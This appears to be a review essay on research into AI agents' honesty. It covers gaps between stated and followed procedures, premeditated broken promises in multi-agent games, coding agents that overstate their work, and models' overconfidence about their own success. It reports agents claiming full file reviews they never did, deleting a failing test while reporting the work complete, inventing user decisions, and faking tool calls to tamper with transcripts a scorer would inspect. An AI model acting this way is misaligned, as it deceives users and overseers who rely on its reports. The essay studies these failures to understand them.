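Sometimes the method is what the user cares about. An auditor may ask an assistant to open every file individually, because a quick scan could miss something. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether models that agree to such a procedure follow it. Six models had 50 files to check, with one tool that read a single file and another that processed them in a batch. Shin defines the compliance gap as

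CG = VCR − ACR

where VCR is the share of sessions in which the model says it will follow the procedure, and ACR is the share in which the log shows that it did. If a model always agrees and never complies, the gap is 100 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 had exactly this result in ten sessions with the default wording.

The models' behaviour depended heavily on the wording. With the default wording, none of the six read a single file individually. The table shows the average share of files they read individually with three other wordings:

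| Model | "do NOT batch read" | "deadline tomorrow" | "as a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% |

Shin emphasises the result with the default wording, but describes that wording only as "check these files". If the user asked for nothing more specific, using the batch tool broke no instruction, though a model that had said it would read each file still did not do what it said. The first column of the table is a clearer test because the user explicitly ruled out the batch tool. In that condition, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually, while GPT-4o read none. Mentioning a deadline made every model read more files individually, which is odd if models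 take shortcuts because they are quicker.

In another experiment, Shin removed the batch tool for three models. Llama 3.3 then read 24% of the files individually, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini went from reading none individually to reading all of them, for an average of 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini had therefore been able to follow the procedure before. Reading the files one by one was now the only way to do the task, so the change didn't make these two models more faithful to their stated plans. Removing the alternative may still be the most reliable fix for a user who needs a particular method. A single mid-session correction also worked in all 30 sessions with the default wording.

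Models can take shortcuts even without a batch tool. In a privacy task with no such tool, they had to scan documents for personal data, mask it, and only then analyse the documents. They followed this order in only 4% of sessions. When the procedure was to record a reason for each decision, they followed it in 97% of sessions.

Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards text that looks helpful. Recorded reasons appear in the reply, while masking mostly doesn't. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment varied the reward to test it. Writing down reasons may also be easier for a language model than following a fixed sequence of operations.

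The models date from 2024 and 2025, and all have stronger successors. The rates may not hold for current agents.

### What the two theorems prove

Shin also presents two theorems, but both prove less than intended. One is meant to show that the compliance gap is inevitable under a common kind of training, and the other that nobody can detect it from text alone.

The argument for inevitability uses *y* for what the model writes and *b* for what it does, and has three stated premises:

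| Premise | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The agent's usefulness to the user depends on *b* | Yes, if the user needs a particular method |
| The reward in training depends only on *y* | Yes, when people rate written replies, but not when training checks whether code passes its tests |
| The same *y* can accompany different *b* | Yes, since "I'll read each file" can precede 50 separate readings or one batch call |

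If all three hold, the reward is the same whether the model reads the files or takes the shortcut, so training doesn't favor the method the user wants. That is a weakness, but training doesn't favor the shortcut either. A model that always says it will read each file and always does so, though not always in the same order, satisfies the premises and can earn the highest reward with a compliance gap of zero.

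To reach its conclusion, the proof has to assume in its last step that training pushes models to make promises while their behaviour favours shortcuts. This may often be true, because shortcuts take fewer actions, but it is an empirical claim about models, and most of what the theorem was supposed to establish depends on it. The theorem also doesn't show how large the gap is.

The argument about detection relies on the *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory. Let *B* be the agent's behaviour, *Y* its text, and *f*(*Y*) the verdict of someone who has only the text. Then

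I(*B*; *f*(*Y*)) ≤ I(*B*; *Y*)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The verdict can't contain more information about the behaviour than the text does, however clever the reader. If an agent writes exactly the same report whether or not it read the files, no amount of study will reveal which it did.

The inequality does not show that the text contains little information. If an agent always mentioned the batch tool when it used it, a reader could detect every case, and the inequality would still hold. To rule this out, Shin considers only the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict,

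*D* = *B* − E[*B* | *Y*]

and assumes that *D* is statistically independent of *Y*. Here E[*B* | *Y*] is the average behaviour that goes with a given text.

For a yes-or-no question, this assumption makes the theorem nearly trivial. Let *B* be 1 if the agent followed the procedure and 0 if it didn't. Suppose agents followed it in 90% of the sessions where they wrote a detailed report and in 50% of those where they wrote a vague one. Then *D* is either 0.1 or −0.9 after a detailed report, and either 0.5 or −0.5 after a vague one. The possible values of *D* depend on the text, so the assumption fails. It holds only if the text always shows whether the agent complied, or if agents comply equally often whatever they write. The theorem excludes the first case, in which *D* is always 0 and a reader could detect every violation. In the second, the text gives no information about compliance to begin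 with.

Shin had nine people judge 29 sessions from the text alone. They barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.13), and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. A group that distrusted every reply would also score zero, so this result does not measure how well people catch violations. Language models acting as judges were right in 40–53% of cases on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. Fixed rules applied to the log were right at least 95% of the time. The log was a much better guide than the text in these sessions, which is a good practical reason to keep logs.

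### Breaking promises that a model could keep

In all these tests, an agent might have failed because it lost track of its plan or couldn't manage a step. Simple games rule out these explanations because the player can always take the action it announced. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, a model that says it will order the cheap meal is able to do so, but it has an incentive to order the expensive one. The group splits the restaurant bill equally, so the other diners pay most of the extra cost. If everyone orders the expensive meal, though, they all end up worse off than if everyone had ordered the cheap one.

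In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six such games. The models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, but the researchers had chosen the announcements for them. For most of the models, the reasoning before a departure usually contained no acknowledgment that the model was breaking a promise. The models may have disregarded their promises, or they may never have treated the announcements as their own.

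In a second experiment, the models made their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose an action after seeing the others' announcements. The researchers counted a broken promise as premeditated if the agent's private plan already contained a different action from the one it announced, and the agent then took the planned action.

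The same model could keep nearly all of its announcements in one game and almost none in another. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least hard-working member of the group, but broke 61.9% in one where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss for everyone. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games where models broke their announcements most often, over 90% of the broken announcements were premeditated, meaning that the model had written a private plan to announce one thing and do another. Shi and colleagues point out that the plan is also text the model generated, so it may not reflect the process that produced the action. Even so, such a plan is much better evidence of deception than a mismatch between announcement and action alone.

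Not all of these broken promises were for gain. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements and Llama 98.4%. The GPT-5.2 agents settled on the expensive meal and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced "expensive" but then ordered the cheap meal, which helped the group and earned them 2.99 each, almost the 3.00 they would have earned with full cooperation.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the volunteering game, where only 4.5% of its broken promises were premeditated. It usually changed course after hearing the other agents' announcements, and did so more often in later rounds. Shi and colleagues interpret this as learning to leave the volunteering to others. Under Cohen and Levesque's rule, however, an agent that has promised to volunteer may drop that goal if it learns that someone else will do it, because it no longer has a reason to volunteer. But the other agents'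 promises are no more binding than its own, and nobody volunteers if every agent reasons this way.

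## Do coding agents' reports match the work they did?

An agent that breaks a promise may have learned something while working that justified the change. That reason can't excuse an inaccurate final report, because the agent writes the report after the work, when the log already records what happened. Accuracy matters most when a developer hands over a task and comes back later, since the report may be the only account of the work that anyone reads.

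### One session in three records

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix reminders that arrive an hour late. The session might leave these records:

| Record | Content | Types of action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "I'll read the scheduler code, fix the time zone and run the tests" | Read, write, execute |
| Log | Opens the scheduler code, the settings and the test file, edits the settings, opens the settings again | Read, read, read, write, read |
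| Report | "I fixed the time zone and ran the tests" | Write, execute |

The fix may be genuine, but the claim about the tests is false. The agent opened the test file and never ran it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich made this comparison for real sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. They assigned each step to one of six types and compared the resulting sequences. *Omission* is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

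omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to / all logged actions)

In the example, only the edit corresponds to a claim, so omission is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Across 5,115 real sessions, omission averaged 90.6%.

The high omission rate mainly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Because the method matches each claim to at most one action, a report of that length omits at least 93% of the actions, however good it is. Short reports also lower the score on a second measure. When a language model tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone, its F1 score averaged 20%, but naming four of 59 actions correctly would score only 13%. Few developers want to read about every file the agent opened, and omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

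The researchers also asked whether a report resembles the plan more than the log, and called this *repair*. Their measure uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of action types that occurs in the same order in two records, with gaps allowed. For a report *R* with |*R*| steps, a plan *P* and a log *L*,

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

In the example, both steps in the report appear in the plan and one appears in the log, so the repair score is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

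The median score in real sessions was zero, and 38.7% of sessions scored above zero. Scores tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this as reports drifting back towards plans that the agents had abandoned.

Part of the rise follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. Repair then can't be positive, whatever the report claims. The definitions don't require repair to be positive when an agent departs far from its plan, so some of the drift may be real.

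The measure also can't detect many false claims. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but its commands had only searched the test files. The measure counts both searching by command and running tests as "execute", so the claim would match the log.

To find false claims in agents' reports, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model decide whether the log supported each claim that simple rules couldn't settle. A human coder then checked 99 of the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, while the coder accepted 36%, and agreement between them was low (kappa = 0.185). In 37 of their 44 disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the coder rejected. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the resulting estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported.

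### Reviews that skip files

It is easier to check whether an agent opened the files it says it read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test called OverclaimBench around this question. Its five tasks ask for a one-page brief on a set of files:

| Task | Files |
|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 |
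| Review of infrastructure settings | 100 |
| Decision on whether to release payments software | 221 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 |
| Plan for a software team's next round of work | 519 |

The prompt also asks the agent to explain how it decided the scope of its review. Each set of files is short enough for every commercial model tested to take in at once, so length alone didn't prevent an agent from reading everything.

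A file counted as opened if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. A language model then compared each of those agents' reports with the list of unopened files. It classified 19.6% of the reports as admitting that the review was incomplete, 27.5% as not mentioning it, and 52.8% as claiming a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, 80.4% of these reports, misleading.

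In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all "in full". GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 once reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and described the unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

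Models differed in how they misled, as these seven show:

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete: admitted it | Incomplete: didn't mention it | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
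| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Opus 5 admitted gaps most often, but whenever it failed to admit one, it made an explicitly false claim. Grok-4.6 rarely made false claims and usually didn't mention the gap. Which model did better depends on how one weighs omissions against false claims. Omissions are the milder fault because searching selectively can be a sensible way to review a large project, but here the user had asked about scope. The commercial models ran in their makers' own harnesses, which may account for some of the differences.

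Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted gaps in their review missed even more, 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot.

Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claim therefore doesn't cause an agent to miss defects, but it changes how the user responds, because someone who believes the agent read everything has no reason to check the unopened files.

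These rates don't carry over to coding work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. On the other hand, their definition of an opened file favours the agents. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol once found all three defects and reported reading all 240 proofs, and the run counted as complete although its tools had returned 57% of the lines. The language model that judged the reports gave the same verdict eight times out of eight for 91.1% of the incomplete runs. But a judge can be consistently lenient, so this doesn't show that people would agree with its verdicts.

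### Sharing the reading among subagents

Agents can start *subagents*, which do part of the work and report back. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues forbade six models to use subagents in 600 runs and required them to use subagents in another 600.

| Result | Forbidden | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |
| Incomplete reviews, as a share of all runs | 57% | 33% |
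| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 81% | 94% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

The researchers emphasise the third row and conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. The last row, which follows from their counts, is more encouraging for users, who would receive about a third fewer misleading reports with subagents.

The remaining incomplete reviews may also be harder to report accurately. A subagent could wrongly claim to have read its share, and the main agent could repeat the claim without knowing it is false. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

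### What happens in ordinary use

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding agent sessions for Transluce, an AI research organisation. Some came from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang used a language model to look for *overselling*, messages that would make a reasonable user think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly tested than the evidence supported.

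It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. The two sets of sessions involved different models, users and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

By contrast, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports, or 37.2%. Both studies sampled SWE-chat, so the kind of work can't explain much of the difference from Transluce's 1.8%. The amount of text examined can't explain it either, because Transluce judged each session by its worst moment while Yang and colleagues examined one report per session, which should have given Transluce the higher rate.

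Most of the difference comes from how serious a case had to be to count. Transluce counted overselling as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. It also had a second model argue the agent's side in every severe case, to remove false alarms. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user, but its question tool returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a user decision for each one and saved the decisions in a file for other agents to follow. In another case, which Transluce's rules count as overselling but not as severe, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login. Yang and colleagues set no minimum for harm, and one of their examples of an unfaithful claim is a wrong count of unfinished tasks.

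| Study | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a full review, or silence about a gap | 55% of runs |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a full review only | 36% of runs |
| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim about the work | 37% of reports |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions that the report doesn't mention | 91% of actions |

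The figures in the second and third rows are similar by coincidence. Smyth and colleagues counted one specific falsehood in demanding tasks, while Yang and colleagues counted many kinds of error in everyday tasks, including wrong explanations of why a program had failed.

### Real work, wrong conclusion

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 unfaithful claims that users challenged and agents then admitted. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. The sample leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The individual cases show why such claims are hard to catch.

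In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change to a project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the project's main repository, while the pull request tracked a contributor's separate copy. In another case, an agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version. Checking only whether the agent had uploaded something or tested the service's health would have missed both errors. Catching them requires checking which copy or version each action affected.

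After a user challenged a false report, resolving the problem took a median of three more user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent time. A few much longer cases raised the average time to 12.7 minutes. Across all the challenged cases, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages, compared with 18% in other sessions. The software was also still broken in many of these cases, so the false report may not be the main reason for the dissatisfaction.

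An undetected error can do more harm when later work depends on it. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given separately and 51% of those in chains. They declared a request done once their own tests passed. When those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Telling an agent once that its work was wrong and letting it try one repair raised completion in chains to 59%.

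Yang and colleagues turned the patterns they had found into a checker called FaithDetector. It uses GPT-6 Astra to check an agent's report against the record of its work for four kinds of discrepancy: misreported observations, evidence about the wrong thing, overstated success and faulty explanations. They compared it with simply asking the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

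| Measure | Simple question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 60% | 87% |
| Alarms that were correct | 79% | 91% |

These scores are far better than those of the judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rejected, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because FaithDetector used a newer model and more detailed instructions, and the claims came from different samples. Yang and colleagues also warn that their own labels may share some of the detector's errors. In one false alarm, an agent said that installing some packages had created a certain file. Such installations normally create it, and the file hadn't existed before, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

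### Does the agent know that its report is false?

A report can be false because the agent is mistaken. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, Gupta's agents were right only 53% of the time, so many of them could have reported broken work as finished without any sign of a problem.

Ignorance is a poor explanation when an agent claims to have used a tool it doesn't have. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by Transluce in April 2025, reports that OpenAI's reasoning model claimed to have run code for users, although it had no way to run any. As with a false "reminder set" message, this doesn't show whether the model represented the claim as false or simply continued the conversation as a programmer with a computer would.

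A model's written reasoning can provide better evidence. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, to run a piece of code exactly as written and give the result. They report that the model's reasoning frequently reveals intentional deception when a request exceeds its abilities, as this one did. In a coding session that Zhang describes, the agent deleted a failing test that it couldn't convert to a new format. In its reasoning, it wrote "There's one test that I removed", but the summary it wrote immediately afterward marked the test conversion as complete.

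OverclaimBench offers weaker evidence of this kind. An agent that opened one of 240 proofs had the record of its tool calls in its context, so it had the information to report accurately. But it may not have used that information when writing, since models in TriggerBench often failed to mention facts they could retrieve.

Smyth and colleagues also describe a case where the agent may have been sincere. They gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, and in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form, then certified that it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the one it was given. The researchers treat this as a possible interpretation because they observed only the reports.

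The clearest signs of intent come from the 2026 incident at Hugging Face. According to Smyth and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and were testing ways to tamper with them. These agents were attacking another company's systems, so the incident is a poor guide to ordinary coding, but it shows that checking a report against a log works only if the agent can't alter the log.

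### What training may have rewarded

Most explanations of overclaiming start with how developers score a model's work during training. Suppose an agent reads 74 of 240 proofs and can report either that number or that it read them all. A grader who sees only the report may prefer the second version, in which case training would make such false claims more likely. This is a form of *specification gaming*, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without achieving what its developers wanted.

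OpenAI has attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues cite work with human raters that supports this explanation. Raters thought assertive answers were more factual than they were, and training on people's ratings made models more convincing without making them correspondingly more correct. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised a judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

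Some judges are harder to fool. In another experiment that Yang and colleagues mention, fixed persuasive answers that contained nothing about the task beat a competing model less than 1% of the time. The explanation therefore depends on what graders can see and how they score it, and outsiders usually don't know either for commercial models.

*Goal misgeneralisation* could explain overclaiming even if no grader was ever fooled. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, doing the work and claiming to have done it would always have been rewarded together. A model might learn either, and the difference would appear only when a real task was long or tedious. This fits the finding that smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. But specification gaming fits it too, because longer tasks take more work while a false claim still takes one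 sentence. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether training included runs in which the agent claimed work it hadn't done, and how the graders scored them.

The way developers assign rewards may also contribute to inaccurate reports. Developers often give one score to an entire run, so a false statement in a successful run gets the same credit as the work itself. As with Shin's argument about procedures, this leaves false statements uncorrected but gives a model no reason to prefer them. Smyth and colleagues agree that a single score would favour overclaiming only if reports that look successful also receive higher scores.

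Halstead and Westover suggest that a more specific cause could be *deliberative alignment*, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering. They argue that this method could predictably lead to deception about difficult requests. They present this as a hypothesis, and list rival hypotheses and experiments that could distinguish between them.

None of this work has varied only the reward and measured how a coding agent's reports changed. The closest thing to such a test comes from OpenAI, which trained later models on impossible tasks, rewarded them for admitting failure, and reported that false claims of the kind o3 made became less common. Yet the GPT-5.6 models, released after that training was introduced, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The training may still have helped, since nobody has tested the same models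 without it. Unlike the training tasks, OverclaimBench's tasks could be completed, and a model that has learned to admit it can't do a task may not have learned to admit it stopped early.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring reports separately from the work. A grader would see three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one overcautious. All three would get the same task score, but the accurate one would get the highest reporting score. The overcautious report matters because penalizing only false claims would teach agents to say less. An agent that had added a feature in six places and claimed seven could avoid the penalty by mentioning none of them. A detector could supply the scores cheaply, but training against an imperfect one might teach agents to make the false claims it misses, and FaithDetector misses about one in eight.

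## Can a model predict whether it will succeed?

Even an honest report of failure comes after the agent has spent the time and money. A user deciding whether to hand over a task would rather know first how likely the agent is to succeed, which is a different question from whether the task is possible at all.

Early work on this question concerned facts. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know", and showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed". A model that can tell whether it knows the capital of France may still have little idea whether it can fix a bug, because the fix depends on a series of file edits, commands and test runs.

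### Four measures on ten tasks

A model's *overconfidence* is its average estimated chance of success minus its actual success rate. If it estimates an 80% chance of success on each of ten tasks and succeeds at three, its overconfidence is 80% − 30%, or 50 percentage points.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) also catches errors that would cancel out in an average, such as estimates that are too high for hard tasks and too low for easy ones. It puts similar estimates into groups and averages the gap between estimates and results. With *N* tasks in total and *n*ᵦ of them in group *b*,

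ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |success rate in *b* − average estimate in *b*|

Here all ten estimates fall into one group, so the ECE is |0.3 − 0.8| = 0.5.

The *Brier score* compares each estimate *p*ᵢ with its outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

In the example, this is (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.46. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every outcome correctly and with certainty would score 0.

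Discrimination needs a separate measure, usually *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The model in the example gives every task the same estimate, so every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5.

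| Estimates for the ten tasks | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 50 points | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 30% for every task | 0 points | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the three successes, 70% for the seven failures | 46 points | 0.52 | 0.35 | 1 |

Lowering every estimate from 80% to 30% makes the model perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 because subtracting the same amount from every estimate doesn't change their order. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that if a model's estimate is always its average success rate, its estimates are perfectly calibrated but give no information about which tasks will succeed. The estimates of the model in the last row are far too high, but they separate the successes from the failures perfectly.

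### When an attempt is worth making

How much a bad estimate costs depends on the stakes. Suppose success earns *g*, failure costs ℓ, and declining earns nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected gain from trying is

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × ℓ

which is positive when

*p* > ℓ / (*g* + ℓ)

If success earns a dollar and failure costs a dollar, an attempt makes money on average when the chance of success is above 50%. If failure costs four dollars, the threshold is 80%. More generally, if success earns *g* dollars, failure costs ℓ dollars, and every attempt uses *k* dollars' worth of computing, the threshold is (ℓ + *k*) / (*g* + ℓ).

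With one-dollar stakes, the model that estimates 80% for every task accepts all ten and loses $4, while the one that estimates 30% declines them all and breaks even. The model that ranks the tasks perfectly also loses $4, because its estimates of 70% and 90% are both above the threshold and it accepts every task. If someone who knew its record subtracted 30 points from each estimate, it would accept only the three tasks it can do and earn $3. Better calibration can therefore prevent a loss, but making a profit also requires discrimination.

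### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families could predict their success on 1,140 Python coding tasks. The models first estimated how likely they were to solve each task, and separately tried to solve it. Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

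Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt included a warning that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Most models still did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

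In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts one after another. Each paid a dollar if the model solved a coding task and charged a dollar if it failed. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result of each contract it accepted. The contracts came from 271 tasks that all the models tested so far had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. The researchers used all 512 sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average. A perfect predictor would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

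GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. Declining contracts at random would have left its expected profit at zero. Sonnet could probably already rank the tasks to some extent, but it profited from that ranking only once it stopped accepting nearly all of them.

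No model fully corrected its overconfidence. On average, the models still put their chance of success on the ninth contract above 50%, although the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

Every model could solve the good contracts and none could solve the bad ones, so a model could do well by estimating how hard a task is for language models in general. High profits therefore don't show that a model can assess its own particular strengths.

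### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational, given that they overestimated their chances of success. If a model believes it has an 85% chance of earning a dollar and a 15% chance of losing one, accepting is reasonable. The decision turns out badly because the real chance of earning the dollar is 50%.

To test this, they looked for a threshold that separated the estimates at which a model accepted from those at which it declined. The threshold could change with the model's profit so far, *w*. At the threshold *t*, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining:

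*t* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Here *u* is the agent's utility, the value it attaches to a given profit. The scale of *u* is arbitrary, so one can set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. If a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 80%, then *u*(−1) = −4, and losing a dollar matters to it four times as much as gaining one. Every model was averse to risk in this sense. This explains why a small drop in estimates could sharply reduce acceptances by moving many contracts below a high threshold.

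The models did keep to their thresholds quite consistently. The second part of the test, that utility must rise with profit, adds nothing. The equation can be rearranged as

*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*) = ((1 − *t*) / *t*) × (*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1))

so any threshold between 0 and 1 produces a utility that rises with profit, however strange the thresholds are. Some of the risk aversion may also come from the prompt, which told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

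It is also easier for the model to act consistently when it writes its estimate and decision on the same line, as it did here. The bidders in Zhu and colleagues' auctions had the same advantage, and their actions also closely matched their words. In the experiment with the broken search tool, Zhang and colleagues asked for estimates separately from the agent's actions, and Llama 3.1 8B rarely acted on its estimates.

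The match may have another explanation. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models learned only afterwards that they could either give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four non-reasoning models, the confidence rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For ratings on a labelled scale, the median difference in AUROC was 0.13. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models.

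A model's stated confidence may therefore reflect how willing it is to commit to an answer, as well as how likely the answer is to be right. If the same is true of the contracts, the model's estimates and decisions would agree because both reflect that willingness, so their agreement wouldn't show that the model used its estimates to decide.

### Before, during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues used 499 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified to test whether an agent's estimates of its own success improve as it learns more about a task. After every tool call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

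All ten models were overconfident throughout, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their discrimination, or ability to tell tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, improved at first because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on the other tasks too. Only four models discriminated significantly better at the end than after their first tool call, and reasoning models did no better than the rest.

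Kaddour and colleagues studied 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent did the work, and a second, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the work began, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it saw the record of what the first agent had done so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

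| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| *Actual success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

After the work, the estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex was 73%, more than double its 35% success rate. With only 100 tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 44%, but the gap is much too large to be sampling error.

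Confidence fell during the work, unlike that of the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. At the three-quarter mark, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was ten points too low, although the paper's abstract describes all its results as overconfident. The prompt's instruction to the second agent to look for signs of confusion may have contributed to this. The drop in confidence was mostly uninformative, because it was similar in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. At the three-quarter mark, the AUROC for Opus 4.5 was 0.52. Gemini was an exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

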